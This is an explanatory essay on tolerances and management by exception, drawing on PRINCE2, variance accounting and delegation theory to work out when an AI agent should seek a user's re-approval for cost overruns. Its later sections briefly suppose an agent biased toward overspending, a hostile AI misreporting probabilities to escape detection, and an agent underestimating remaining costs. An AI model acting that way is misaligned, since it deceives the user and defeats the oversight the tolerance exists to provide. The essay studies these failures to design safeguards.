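# Tolerance thresholds and management by exception as triggers for re-approval

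## What a tolerance is and how PRINCE2 uses it

A tolerance is a preset limit on how far work may depart from an approved plan before the people doing it must go back to whoever approved it. Project managers have long used such limits, and some governments write them into law for large public programmes. The same kind of limit could apply to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment method.

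Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a trip to a conference. The agent proposes a train ticket for £150 and two hotel nights for £250, £400 in all, and the user approves. Before the agent books, the hotel raises its price and the total becomes £418. Most users would probably want the agent to go ahead, but would want to hear about it first if the total had risen to £600. How large must a deviation be before the agent asks the user again?

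### The basic terms

The approved £400 is the baseline, the figure from which one measures deviation. According to Government Project Delivery's *Glossary*, the UK government's official list of project terms, an approved baseline can change only through change control, a formal procedure for assessing and deciding on changes. Government Project Delivery points out in its guidance on controlling work that terms such as "late" and "over budget" have no meaning without a baseline.

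Suppose the user also allowed the agent to go 5% over. The tolerance is then £20, and a total of £418 needs no new approval. A breach is a deviation larger than the tolerance, here any total above £420. A forecast breach is one that has not happened yet but will if the latest estimate is right. For example, if the agent has spent £150 on the train and then finds no hotel for less than £290, it can work out that the trip will cost at least £440.

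Cost tolerance applies to the forecast total, F = S + R, where S is the amount spent so far and R is the estimated cost of the remaining work. If the baseline is B and the plan allows U above it and L below it, a breach is forecast as soon as F > B + U or F < B − L. An ordinary spending cap, like the limit on a payment card, compares only S with the ceiling. It would let the agent buy a train ticket even after the forecast total for the trip had risen to a price at which the user might no longer want to go.

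If the agent forecast a breach, it would have to give the user an exception report, which is a document for the approver that sets out the actual or forecast breach, its cause, the options and a recommendation. Escalation means passing a decision to the person or body that granted the authority to act. Re-approval is the approver's new decision to let the changed work continue. When the approver is a user, re-approval is the user's new consent.

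If the user consents to £440, that figure becomes the current baseline, while £400 remains the original baseline. This is called rebaselining, and it resets the measured deviation to zero. A later total of £460 would be within 5% of the current baseline but 15% above the £400 that the user first approved.

Management by exception is the name for the whole arrangement, in which the approver delegates work within tolerances and becomes involved only when somebody exceeds one or forecasts that they will. (Researchers on automation use the phrase in another sense, for a machine that acts unless a person vetoes it, and contrast it with management by consent, where the machine proposes each action and waits for a person to approve it.)

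### Taylor's exception principle

Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management", presented an early version of management by exception to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers in 1903. The book edition, *Shop Management* (Taylor, 1911), describes a senior manager "fairly swamped" by letters and reports and feeling bound to initial each one. Under Taylor's "exception principle", the manager receives only condensed reports that compare results with past averages or with standards. An assistant reads these first and points out the exceptions, both the especially good and the especially bad. The manager can then see in a few minutes how the business is doing, which leaves time to consider policy and study the people in important posts.

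With a modern tolerance, as in Taylor's scheme, somebody compares results with a standard, and a deviation in either direction counts. But Taylor gave no figure at which a deviation becomes an exception, so the assistant had to judge, and work continued while the manager read the reports. Taylor's principle filtered information. A tolerance, as project managers now use the word, also limits authority, because the person doing the work no longer has permission to carry on past a certain figure.

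### Seven tolerances and four levels

PRINCE2, short for "PRojects IN Controlled Environments", is the British project management method that has worked this out in most detail. *PRINCE2, a method in the making* (2011) traces it to a standard that the UK government adopted for its computing projects in the 1970s. The first PRINCE followed in 1989 and the general-purpose PRINCE2 in 1996. "Manage by exception" is one of its seven principles, and a project must apply all seven to count as a PRINCE2 project.

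The current (seventh) edition of PRINCE2 dates from 2023 and has seven kinds of tolerance. Earlier editions had six, and Innovative Learning's summary of the changes lists sustainability as the addition. The examples below are teaching examples from Knowledge Train's *Exception management in PRINCE2*. The last column shows where the project keeps each limit and is based on prince2.wiki's *Progress*.

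| Tolerance | Example of a limit | Where the project-level limit stands |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A stage may end up to two weeks off its planned date | Project plan |
| Cost | Spending may vary by 5% either way from the budget | Project plan |
| Quality | Software must meet 98% to 100% of its specification | Descriptions of the products |
| Scope | All essential features, with 20% flexibility on optional ones | Project plan |
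| Benefits | The expected rise in income may vary by 2% either way | Business case |
| Risk | Threats may cost at most 10% of the budget together and 5% singly | Business case |
| Sustainability | Carbon emissions may vary by 5% either way from the target | Business case |

Having more than two of these tolerances is useful because a manager with firm limits on time and cost, but none on quality or scope, can meet both limits by delivering something worse. The conference agent could likewise stay under £420 by booking a cheaper hotel an hour from the venue, but the user would get a trip they did not approve.

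Each level of management gets its tolerances from the level above. The commissioning organization, which the seventh edition calls the business layer, sets tolerances for the whole project. Within those, the project board, a small group of senior people representing the business, the future users and the suppliers, sets tolerances for each management stage, a part of the project that the board authorizes separately. The project manager runs the stage from day to day and agrees tolerances for each work package, a defined piece of work, with the team manager who will deliver it. Not every kind of tolerance applies at every level. The table on prince2.wiki has no benefits tolerance for work packages, presumably because a team manager cannot control whether sales rise a year later.

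Problems go back up through the same levels of management. A team manager who expects to exceed a work package's tolerance raises an issue with the project manager, who resolves it within the stage if possible and otherwise reports it to the board.

*PRINCE2 2009*, an online summary of that year's edition, describes two problems that can arise without such limits. A project manager who refers every small deviation upward is only monitoring the work, and the board ends up doing the manager's job. A manager who corrects deviations without telling the board may later be criticized for not reporting them sooner, because nobody had written down how much discretion the manager had. Portman (2020), a project consultant, saw the first problem at an organization that was setting up a shared back office for business units in several countries. The project seemed to be off track after a couple of months.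 Interviews suggested that the project manager did not know when to decide alone and so escalated every issue. The remedy was a workshop to agree an acceptable range for scope, time, budget, risk, quality and benefits. Portman reports no before-and-after figures, so the case illustrates the problem but is weaker evidence that agreeing these ranges solves it.

### Why a forecast is enough

In PRINCE2, an exception exists as soon as the project manager can forecast that the stage will end outside its tolerances, even if the stage still has money left.

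The reason is that the board has approved a stage plan, which Thomson (2020), in *Effective project boards for the PRINCE2 method*, calls a "notional contract" between the board and the project manager. The board commits the resources in the plan, and the manager undertakes to deliver the stage's products within the agreed limits. Once the manager can see that this will not happen, the contract can no longer be kept, whatever the accounts show today. *PRINCE2 2009* likewise says that the old contract is no longer viable and the parties need a new one as soon as possible. Early warning also gives the board more options. If it hears of an overrun with half the budget unspent, it can still cut the scope, change supplier or stop. Pawlowski (2023), who works for PeopleCert, the company that owns PRINCE2, contrasts this with senior managers having to deal with problems afterwards, when recovery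 may be too difficult or expensive.

The 2009 summary gives the example of a stage with a budget tolerance of £160,000 to £220,000 and a time tolerance of two weeks either way. If the target is £200,000, the manager has £20,000 of room above it and £40,000 below, since the two need not be equal. Suppose that halfway through, the manager has spent £120,000 and expects the rest to cost £90,000. The forecast of £210,000 is over the target but within the tolerance, so the manager carries on without asking anyone. Then a supplier raises a price, which increases the estimate for the remaining work to £105,000 and the forecast to £225,000. The manager must now report to the board because the forecast exceeds the ceiling, even though actual spending is still £100,000 below it.

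Under the 2009 edition, if a stage could exceed a tolerance but the manager still forecasts a recovery, the manager informs the board, or consults the people who check the project on the board's behalf, without raising an exception. For an agent, the equivalent would be a notice that the user can read and ignore.

The trigger depends on the accuracy of the forecast, which comes from the project manager, whose own performance is in question. PRINCE2 addresses this through regular reports and project assurance, in which people other than the project manager check progress for the board. According to the 2009 summary, the board should also treat raising an exception as a sign of good management and respond positively where it can, because a manager who expects blame has a reason to keep the estimate low. The reports come at intervals; prince2.wiki gives the example of fortnightly reports to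 the board and weekly reports from the teams. Software can update a forecast far more often. Government Project Delivery expects reliable AI applications to make checking continuous and flag exceptions as they arise, although it means AI that monitors a project, not an agent that carries one out.

### The report and the board's decision

The exception report is short. Knowledge Train's *PRINCE2 glossary* lists the exception situation, its impact, the available options, a recommendation, and the impact of that recommendation. The project manager draws on the current plan, the latest figures, and the issue and risk registers. prince2.wiki's *Exception report* allows an email, a formal document or a notification in a project management tool, and in urgent cases the manager may report orally and write it up later. For the stage in the example, the manager would need only a few lines to report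 that the supplier has raised its price and the stage will cost £225,000 against a limit of £220,000. The board can pay, drop one optional feature, or change supplier and accept a three-week delay, and the manager recommends dropping the feature.

According to *PRINCE2 2009*, the board may then remove the cause, accept the deviation and adjust the tolerance, ask for more time to consider, reject the recommendation, or ask for an exception plan. *PRINCE2 34 Controlling a Stage (CS) part 9*, which describes an older edition, adds closing the project early and granting a concession, which means accepting a product that falls short of its specification without requiring anyone to fix it.

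An exception plan covers the time from now to the end of the stage. The project manager writes it, and the board reviews it much as it would a new stage plan. Once approved, it replaces the old plan and so rebaselines the stage. Adjusting the tolerance has a different effect, even when the sum is the same. If the board raises the ceiling to £230,000 and keeps the target, every later report will show the stage as £25,000, or 12.5%, over its baseline. If the board approves an exception plan at £225,000, later reports will show no deviation. With the same £20,000 allowance on top, the manager can then spend up to £245,000 before asking again. Both decisions are legitimate, but after an exception plan a reader needs the original baseline to see how far the work has moved.

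Board members can also be the first to recognize an exception, such as when the business around the project changes, and they must then alert the project manager. For example, a user on the board might learn that the conference has moved to another city.

### When the board must ask in its turn

According to the 2009 summary, if the project as a whole is forecast to go outside its tolerances, the board loses its power to run the project, and the decision passes to the organization that commissioned it. The logic is the same as one level down. The board was given permission to spend up to a certain figure, so it cannot authorize the project manager to spend more.

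Suppose the stage in the example belongs to a project with a target of £1,000,000 and an allowance of £30,000 above it. If every other stage is on target, the extra £25,000 brings the project's forecast to £1,025,000, and the board can make the decision itself. But if an earlier stage finished £10,000 over its target, within its own tolerance and so without needing approval, the forecast is £1,035,000. That exceeds the project's £1,030,000 limit, so the board must refer the decision to the level above. Small deviations that need no approval individually can together use up the project's tolerance, which is why PRINCE2 sets a limit for the whole project as well as for its parts.

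Many users of agents sit in the middle of such a ladder. If a firm allows an employee £430 for a conference trip, the employee can approve an agent's request to spend £425. The employee has no authority to approve £440, so the agent would need to ask someone higher up.

### No default percentages

PRINCE2 does not specify how large a tolerance should be. Pawlowski describes the method as "not prescriptive" about how to apply its controls and lists the size of each tolerance among the questions that a project must answer for itself. Portman's *Quick Reference Card PRINCE2 7* (2023) likewise states only that tolerances "are to be agreed" for each of the seven aspects. Knowledge Train's glossary explains management by exception with spending that goes 10% over budget, and ILX's *Understanding tolerances in PRINCE2 Project Management* (2025) offers 5% on cost or two weeks on time. These are teaching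 examples, and nobody seems to have derived them from project data. By contrast, the US Congress wrote the percentages for the Nunn-McCurdy Act into law.

ILX, a training firm, says that limits that are too tight leave the manager no room for normal variation, and limits that are too wide lead to late escalation. It advises basing them on realistic forecasts, the nature of the work, the team's experience and the organization's appetite for risk. That advice is sensible, but it does not produce a number, and PRINCE2 has no ready-made figure for an agent either. Its structure can be borrowed, though: several limits at once, a trigger based on forecasts, and a rule about who may widen a limit.

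### What surveys of users found

The method is much better documented than how project boards work in practice. The main study of that practice came from the Queensland University of Technology in 2010. Richard Sargeant was its chief investigator, working with four colleagues from business and engineering (PR Newswire, 2010). Its three sponsors all had a stake in the method: the APM Group accredited PRINCE2 training, the UK Office of Government Commerce owned PRINCE2, and TSO published the manuals.

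According to APM Group's *International Research Confirms PRINCE2 Framework and PRINCE2 Advantages Underpin Project Success*, the researchers approached more than 500 project managers in Britain, the United States, Europe and Australia. Not all of them necessarily replied, and the announcement doesn't include a response rate. The study used concept mapping, in which participants brainstormed statements about PRINCE2 and sorted them into groups, and the researchers applied cluster analysis. The statements were rated from 1 for low agreement to 5 for high. The study therefore measures experienced managers' opinions rather than the outcomes of their projects.

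The participants agreed strongly that PRINCE2 was robust and comprehensive, and they attributed its problems to organizations rather than to the method. *PRINCE2, a method in the making* reports that the main complaint was poor performance by project sponsors and boards, along with a sense that organizations either did not know how to implement PRINCE2 properly or lacked the commitment. The APM Group similarly said that organizations gave project governance too little priority and often handed the work to staff who had no authority to make decisions. Neither account gives figures for how many boards set tolerances or how many acted on the exception reports they received.

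A more recent survey by PeopleCert, which owns the method, is less useful. *The PRINCE2 Project Management Effect* reports that 94% of respondents called more than three quarters of their PRINCE2 projects successful, and that 86% delivered on time. But these respondents were rating their own work for the company that certifies them, there was no comparison group, and the headline results do not isolate tolerances from the rest of the method. Rose (2023), a co-author of the seventh edition, offers limited evidence that people on training courses often found the exception procedure challenging, and says the new edition moved it into the chapter on progress to give it a proper place.

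The Queensland finding about boards is the most relevant to agents, though it is based on opinion and was funded by sponsors with a commercial interest. The sponsors had no reason to want it exaggerated, but they might well have preferred blame to fall on boards rather than on their product. If the finding is right, the weak point in management by exception is the approver. Even if a project manager forecasts correctly and reports on time, the limit won't work if the person who receives the report doesn't read it or has no power to say no.

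## Theory: when a deviation is worth an interruption

PRINCE2 lets its users decide how large a tolerance should be. Decision theory can narrow the choice by placing the limit where the benefit of asking the approver equals the burden of asking.

### The basic rule

Suppose an agent finds that a task will cost more than the user approved. If it carries on without asking, there is a chance p that the user would have refused or redirected it. In that case the user loses an amount L compared with what they would have chosen, so the expected loss is p × L. If the agent asks, the user avoids this loss but pays c, the cost of the interruption and any delay. The agent should therefore ask when

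p × L > c

and carry on otherwise.

We return to the conference trip, now with an approved price of $400. Let c be $3, about five minutes' pay at $36 an hour, and let L equal the overrun. The table gives p × L for this trip and for tasks one-tenth and ten times its size. The values of p are illustrative, but they rise with the overrun, as real ones presumably do.

| Overrun | Chance of refusal (p) | Gain from asking, $40 task | Gain from asking, $400 task | Gain from asking, $4,000 task |
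|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | $0.04 | $0.40 | $4 |
| 10% | 5% | $0.20 | $2 | $20 |
| 15% | 10% | $0.60 | $6 | $60 |
| 30% | 40% | $4.80 | $48 | $480 |

On the $400 trip, asking about a 10% overrun gains $2 and costs $3, so the agent should carry on. At 15%, the gain is $6, so it should ask. If p rises evenly between those two points, the gain equals the cost at an overrun of about 11.5%, so the tolerance should be just above 10%.

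The tolerance is lower when an interruption costs less. It falls to about 7% if the user is already talking to the agent and c is $1, and rises to about 17% if the user is in a meeting and c is $10.

The size of the task matters more. With c back at $3, the tolerance is about 25% on the $40 task and a little under 5% on the $4,000 one. An agent with a flat 10% tolerance would interrupt someone over $5 on the small task and overspend by $400 on the large one without asking. A fixed dollar limit is no better, because the right limits are about $10, $46 and somewhat under $200. These figures assume that whether people object depends on the percentage overrun. If users are more likely to refuse an extra $200 than an extra $2, the limit on the large task should be even lower.

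Defense contracts have a partial remedy. *A Study of the Establishment of Cost and Schedule Variance Thresholds* (Hoang and Quick, 1993) describes a US Air Force policy letter that recommended combining a percentage with a minimum dollar value, so that contractors had to explain a deviation only if it exceeded both. This would prevent the question about $5, but stopping the $400 overspend would also require a maximum in dollars. An industry survey cited in the thesis found that many contracts had one.

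L equals the overrun if the user could have had an equally good trip for the original $400. If no such trip exists and the user would have paid up to $450 to attend, a $480 booking leaves them $30 worse off, so L is $30 rather than the $80 overrun. If the booking is refundable, L may be no more than the trouble of cancelling.

Not every doubt about the user's wishes counts toward p. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a question has no information value if the answer would not change the agent's beliefs, its authority, or the value of anything it might do next. An agent that is sure the user will say yes gains nothing by asking, unless it needs the user's permission to act.

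*Act or Escalate?* (2026), which evaluates when language models hand decisions to people, expresses the same rule as a confidence threshold: a model should go ahead only if its probability of being right is at least 1 − c/L, where c is the cost of interrupting the user and L is the loss if the model is wrong. With a $3 interruption and a $60 overrun, the threshold is 95%, so an agent that is 90% sure the user would agree should still ask.

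The analysis so far assumes that the reviewer is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) instead uses a probability q that the reviewer is right. If finishing the job alone has no extra cost for the agent, it should ask when p > (1 − q) + c/L. Suppose users answer one question in twenty wrongly. At an overrun of 15% on the $400 trip, both sides then equal 10%, so the tolerance rises from 11.5% to 15%. If the reviewer is wrong more often than the agent, the agent should never ask. The Queensland participants' complaint about inattentive project boards is therefore relevant to how large the tolerance should be, as well as to who should sit on the board.

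### What accountants learned about investigating variances

Accountants arrived at a very similar inequality in the early 1960s. A factory sets a standard cost for each operation, and the difference between actual and standard cost is called a variance. A variance may come from chance, because workers and machines never perform identically twice, or from something a manager could fix, such as faulty equipment. Koehler (1967), in *An Evaluation of Conventional and Statistical Methods of Accounting Variance Control*, reports that accountants commonly investigated variances above 10%, a figure they chose by intuition, judgment and experience. Statisticians proposed quality-control limits instead, but *Rules for Investigating Cost Variances* objected that these limits did not explicitly account for what an investigation costs or what a correction saves.

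Bierman, Fouraker and Jaedicke (1961) included both. Their model recommends an investigation when (1 − P) × L > C, where P is the probability that the variance came from chance alone, L is the present value of the loss from leaving a real fault in place, and C is the cost of investigating. Koehler works through an example of Bierman's in which a firm budgets $10,000 a year for an expense and spends $13,000. A fault would repeat the $3,000 overrun for four years, a loss with a present value of about $9,000 at 10% interest. An investigation costs $40, so the manager should investigate unless P is above (9,000 − 40)/9,000, or 99.6%. Bierman puts P at 62%, so the manager investigates.

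Koehler found several faults in this. The 62% is the share of unfavorable chance variances that would be $3,000 or more, but P in the formula should be the probability that this particular variance came from chance. In a firm where nothing ever goes wrong, every variance comes from chance, so P is 100%, yet Bierman's method could still give 30%. A developer could easily make the same mistake with an agent. The developer might know that 5% of bookings run over by a tenth or more, but can't infer from that how many users would refuse such an overrun.

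Koehler also estimated the chance of a fault going unnoticed until the fourth year at about 3%. But this hardly matters here, because reducing L from $9,000 to $3,000 only lowers the critical probability from 99.6% to 98.7%. A rough estimate of L is good enough when a mistake costs a hundred times as much as a check.

Dyckman (1969) added the manager's prior knowledge to the decision to investigate. Suppose a process is 90% likely to be in order, and this month's cost is three times as likely if the process is out of order as if it is in order. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the process is in order falls to 75%. A second month like it lowers the probability to 50%. The full model also allows for the process going wrong between months. The manager investigates once the probability drops below a trigger value, so several small overruns can together justify a check that none of them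 would justify alone.

*Significance and Investigation of Cost Variances* (Kaplan, 1975) surveys the field's models and sorts them by whether they use one observation or many, and by whether they count the costs and benefits of investigating. Kaplan's own 1969 model uses many observations, counts these costs and benefits, and includes the option of waiting another month for better evidence. Like Dyckman's, it assumes that a process is either working properly or not, and that an investigation can always fix it. Hoang and Quick note that this assumption suits machines better than contracts, since nobody can reverse a general rise in prices. Similarly, an agent that reports a rise in a hotel's price can't bring the old price back, although the user can still choose something else.

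The more elaborate models brought smaller gains than one might expect. Koehler made up data for 1,000 performances of an operation with known causes, and every statistical rule controlled costs better than the 10% cut-off. But *A Simulation Analysis of Alternative Cost Variance Investigation Models* (Magee, 1976) compared seven rules and found a smaller difference. Kaplan's model did best of those without perfect knowledge, but it had no large advantage over investigating whatever exceeded the standard by two standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely costs spread around their average. *Analysis of the Distribution Properties of Cost Variances* (Gribbin, 1989) describes these results and a 1978 field experiment by Jacobs in which none of six models was consistently superior.

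Gribbin then calculated how much using the wrong inputs in a model adds to costs. When the manager assumed a standard deviation of $30 and the true one was $10, total costs over a year nearly doubled, from $121 to $238. Assuming a normal distribution when the real one was skewed mattered much less, adding $3 to $5 to totals of nearly $400 in two of the simulations. For an agent, this suggests that a simple limit could work well if it reflects how much similar tasks usually vary, including how much the agent's own costs vary between runs.

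Hoang and Quick interviewed six people who dealt with thresholds on major US defense contracts, and none used a formal model. The six relied on experience or copied the figures from an earlier contract, and one recalled agreeing the thresholds on the back of a business card. Hoang and Quick suspected that a lack of training was the reason. Magee had earlier suggested another explanation, that even a rational manager who cares about all the costs may prefer a simple rule. Six interviews cannot settle the matter, but this explanation is plausible because complex models had only a small advantage in Magee's simulation.

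### Act, ask or do nothing

An accountant's variance concerns money the firm has already spent, whereas software often has to decide before it acts and can choose not to act. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) gives a rule for this case, which Horvitz developed while building LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. A classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask the user, or do nothing.

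Each option has one value if the user wants the service and another if not. Suppose, on a scale from 0 to 1, that acting is worth 1 if the user wants it and 0 if not, asking is worth 0.9 and 0.7, and doing nothing is worth 0.3 and 0.9. If w is the probability that the user wants the service, the expected values are:

- acting: w
- asking: 0.7 + 0.2w
- doing nothing: 0.9 − 0.6w

Asking is better than doing nothing once w is above 25%, and acting is better than asking once w is above 87.5%. These are the two thresholds in Horvitz's scheme, and they change with the situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting rises. It falls when the user is in a hurry, because a missed opportunity then does more harm.

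The p × L rule covers only the upper threshold, between acting and asking. The lower one also matters for an agent. If the hotel triples its price, the user will almost certainly say no, so the agent can drop that hotel and look for another without asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models how long the agent should keep searching before it asks. In its example, the agent asks at once if a question costs 1.5 units or less, after one failed search if it costs 3, after three if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60. Even a high-cost question is eventually worth asking in this example because each further search also has a cost.

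Horvitz's thresholds are probabilities. According to *Proactive Service Agents*, using the same probability threshold for every task is not generally optimal when actions differ in other ways, such as in the consequences of a mistake. A 90% chance of approval may be enough for a $12 overrun but not for a $1,200 one. Horvitz's paper describes a design and does not measure whether users were better off with its thresholds.

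### Letting the agent choose within an interval

The rule p × L > c assumes that the agent is loyal but unsure what the user wants. Economists who study delegation instead worry that the agent knows more than the principal, the person it acts for, but wants something slightly different. The principal can't pay the agent to behave, and can only decide which choices to permit. According to *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018), economists often trace this theory to the doctoral thesis of Bengt Holmström, in whose model the principal delegates a choice over an interval.

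Suppose the right amount for a user to spend on a hotel is equally likely to be anything from $200 to $300, depending on facts that only the agent knows. The agent always prefers to spend $20 more than the right amount, perhaps because its developer earns a commission. The user's loss is the square of the error, so large errors count for much more than small ones.

If the user allows any price, every booking is $20 too expensive. If the user insists on $250, the typical error (root mean square) is about $29. Under these assumptions, the best set of prices to permit is anything up to $280, which reduces the typical error to about $17. The agent hits this ceiling whenever the right price is between $260 and $300. Those prices average $280, so the ceiling is what the user would choose knowing only that the agent wanted to go at least that high.

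A larger bias lowers the ceiling. Once the agent wants to overspend by $50 or more, it would always book at the ceiling, so its knowledge doesn't help the user, who might as well fix the price at $250.

Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, worked out when an interval is best in more general cases, and found that it is when the agent's preferences are sufficiently close to the principal's. *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) restates the condition. For each state of the facts θ, let G(θ) be the probability of a state no higher than θ, and define

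T(θ) = G(θ) × (the agent's preferred choice at θ − the principal's average ideal choice over all states up to θ).

If T is strictly convex, meaning that its slope keeps rising, the best permitted set is an interval, a single decision or nothing. In the hotel example, with prices rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and a bias of b, T is θ²/2 + bθ. Its slope is θ + b, which rises with θ, so T is strictly convex.

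An interval can fail when the bias changes sharply with the facts, and the principal may then do better to offer two fixed options. It can also fail when the principal doesn't know how likely the various states are. For that case, *Delegation without Priors* (2026) finds that the principal does best with a default that is always available, plus a separate interval offered at random, with a gap between them. The gap excludes small departures from the default, whereas an ordinary tolerance permits small departures from the plan and blocks large ones. The gap presumably helps because a biased agent would always take small departures in its own favor, but may find a large one attractive only when the facts support it. If so, an agent with a reason to overspend might need a narrower tolerance than the p × L rule suggests, or no tolerance at all.

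In most of these models, the agent can't come back and ask for more, which is the step that matters most for re-approval. Some related models come closer. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* mentions work by Ambrus and Egorov (2017) in which the principal makes certain choices burdensome for the agent instead of forbidding them. An exception report has a similar effect, because asking for more takes the project manager time and effort.

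*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, 2025) compares trusting an AI with every problem to trusting it with a particular kind of problem. Trusting it with every problem requires nearly perfect agreement in values and complete confidence in the AI's judgment. Delegating a particular kind of problem can be worthwhile even if the AI's values differ considerably from the user's, because the AI may know more or have better options. This is a reason to set tolerances task by task, apart from the arithmetic about size.

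### Where the assumptions break down

An agent can apply the p × L rule only if it can estimate p, and some evidence suggests that language models are poor at this sort of estimate. In one comparison in *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), a model listed up to five interpretations of what the user needed, gave each a probability, drafted up to four questions and predicted the replies. It then asked the best question if it predicted that the answer would make the leading interpretation sufficiently more probable. Among approved questions, the rank correlation between the model's estimate of a question's value and a judge's rating was 0.00. A policy that rationed questions with a fixed budget earned 3.0 to 4.2 more reward points at the same expected burden on the user.

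This tests the rule only indirectly, because the model estimated how much uncertainty a question would remove, not how much money was at stake, and an agent that has gone over budget at least knows the size of the overrun. The correlation also excludes questions that were never approved, which may make the estimates look worse than they are. Still, it would be unwise to let an agent decide case by case using its own estimate of p without checking that estimate against users' answers.

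A limit can still lead to the right decision when the estimate of p is fairly far off. At a 30% overrun on the $400 trip, asking is worthwhile if p is above 2.5%, so an agent that believes p is 5% when it is 40% will still ask. Mistakes are more likely close to the limit, where gain and cost are nearly equal and a wrong decision loses little. Errors that all go in the same direction are worse, because they shift the limit. *Act or Escalate?* proves, in its own model, that expected cost rises with the size of such a bias.

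The example also assumed that L grows smoothly with the overrun, but real losses can jump. If an employer refuses any claim above $430, a trip that costs $431 could leave the employee to pay all of it, yet the 11.5% tolerance would let the agent spend up to $446 without asking. Delays can cause similar jumps. A train that arrives 20 minutes late may be harmless on most days but useless on the morning of the user's talk. If the user or the agent knows where the loss jumps, the limit should go there, whatever the percentage. The rule also assumes that limits don't change behavior, although people often adjust their figures when they are close to one.

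The assumption that the agent reports truthfully is the hardest to fix by choosing a better threshold. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models a person who relies on an AI without knowing whether it wants to help or hurt them. A hostile AI can misreport how likely various outcomes are, as long as its report is believable enough to escape detection. The paper limits the damage by restricting the AI's information and discretion. An agent that isn't hostile can cause the same problem if it always underestimates the cost of the remaining work, because the forecast total will stay within the tolerance until the money is gone. A spending ceiling that the payment system enforces doesn't depend on the agent's honesty, so there is a case for using one as a backup to the forecast trigger, even though it reacts later.

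Theory alone cannot supply the percentage, because p, L and c are facts about users and tasks, but it can show what a chosen percentage implies. Horvitz observes that a threshold set directly carries hidden assumptions about utilities. A user who allows 10% on a $400 task, when a question costs $3, is acting as if they would refuse 7.5% of $40 overruns. One could check this by having the agent ask about a random sample of overruns near $40, including some inside the tolerance. If users refused 30% of the sample, the 10% tolerance would be too wide, and if they refused 1%, it would be too narrow. Magee, in *Cost Control with Imperfect Parameter Knowledge*, proposed something similar for accountants, who seldom know the values their models require and can use an investigation partly to learn them.

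## The Nunn-McCurdy Act and its record

The US Congress first set percentage limits on cost growth in defense programs in the early 1980s, after the Black Hawk helicopter, the Patriot missile system and other weapons had gone far over their estimates. In 1981 Senator Sam Nunn proposed that the Defense Department notify Congress whenever the cost of a major weapon grew past set limits, and the Senate agreed 94 to 0. That rule applied for only one year. In 1982 Nunn and Representative Dave McCurdy secured a permanent version, now named after them.

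The sponsors expected publicity to restrain spending. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2016), McCurdy later said they had assumed that senior officials would fear a bad reaction from Congress, the White House budget office or the public, and so would ask whether a program was still worth its new price. Senator John Tower, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, was doubtful and compared the reports to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks".

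### Two unit costs and two baselines

The Act covers major defense acquisition programs, the department's most expensive weapons projects. It tracks two figures for each:

- program acquisition unit cost = (development + procurement + construction) ÷ number of units
- procurement unit cost = procurement ÷ number of units to buy

Suppose the department plans to spend $2 billion developing an aircraft and $8 billion buying 100 of them. The program unit cost is $100 million and the procurement unit cost is $80 million. If each aircraft costs $12 million more to build, the procurement figure rises by 15% but the program figure by only 12%. If development costs $1.5 billion more instead, the program figure rises by 15% and the procurement figure does not change. If Congress used only one of the two measures, it would miss one of these overruns.

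The department compares both figures with the program's current and original baselines, and growth in either figure over either baseline is enough for a breach. The percentages below come from the U.S. Code's *Cost growth definitions; applicability of reporting requirements; constant base year dollars*, as it stood in August 2025.

| Type of breach | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline |
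|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% or more | 30% or more |
| Critical | 25% or more | 50% or more |

The calculation uses constant dollars, so general inflation does not count. There is no lower limit, so a fall in cost cannot cause a breach. A delay cannot cause a breach by itself, but a six-month slip in a major milestone requires an extra report to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025). Both unit costs include money the department has not yet spent, so a breach is usually based on a forecast, as in PRINCE2.

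### Who reports to whom

Within 30 days after the end of each quarter, the program manager sends a unit cost report to the service acquisition executive, the official in charge of buying for the Army, Navy or Air Force. Under the U.S. Code, a manager who has "reasonable cause to believe" during a quarter that a unit cost has reached the significant threshold must immediately send a special report. If the executive finds a breach, the department must notify Congress within 45 days after the end of the quarter or the manager's special report.

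Congress also receives a Selected Acquisition Report, the standard status report on a major program. The U.S. Code's *Breach of significant cost growth threshold or critical cost growth threshold* lists 17 items for the report, including the reasons for the increase, any changes to the schedule or the weapon's performance, the steps taken to control costs, and the names of the officers responsible. The report resembles a PRINCE2 exception report, except that it need not set out options or make a recommendation. Nothing more is required after a significant breach, so the lower threshold triggers a notice but leaves the existing decision to continue the program in place.

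If the department does not send the report, it may not commit money to the program's major contracts. The freeze ends once Congress has had the report for 30 days of continuous session, even if Congress has not responded.

### What a critical breach sets off

After a critical breach, the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Defense to find the root cause of the cost growth and estimate the program's cost with its present requirements, its cost with reduced requirements, and the rough cost of the alternatives. The Secretary must also determine how much money other programs would lose because of the growth.

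The Secretary then has to terminate the program unless he or she certifies five things to Congress in writing:

- the program is essential to national security
- no cheaper alternative would meet the military need
- the department's Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation has found the new cost estimates reasonable
- the program matters more than those that will lose money to pay for it
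- its management can control costs from now on

The deadline is 60 days after the Selected Acquisition Report is due, and the root-cause analysis must accompany the certification.

A program that isn't cancelled still loses its most recent milestone approval, the department's formal decision to let it enter its next phase. Milestone B approval lets a program begin full development, and Milestone C approval lets it begin production. The Secretary must restructure the program to address the root cause of the cost growth, and the program must receive a new milestone approval before the department can sign a new contract for it, exercise an option or extend the scope of an existing contract. The official who grants milestone approvals can make exceptions, but must do so personally and only to avoid wasting resources during the restructuring.

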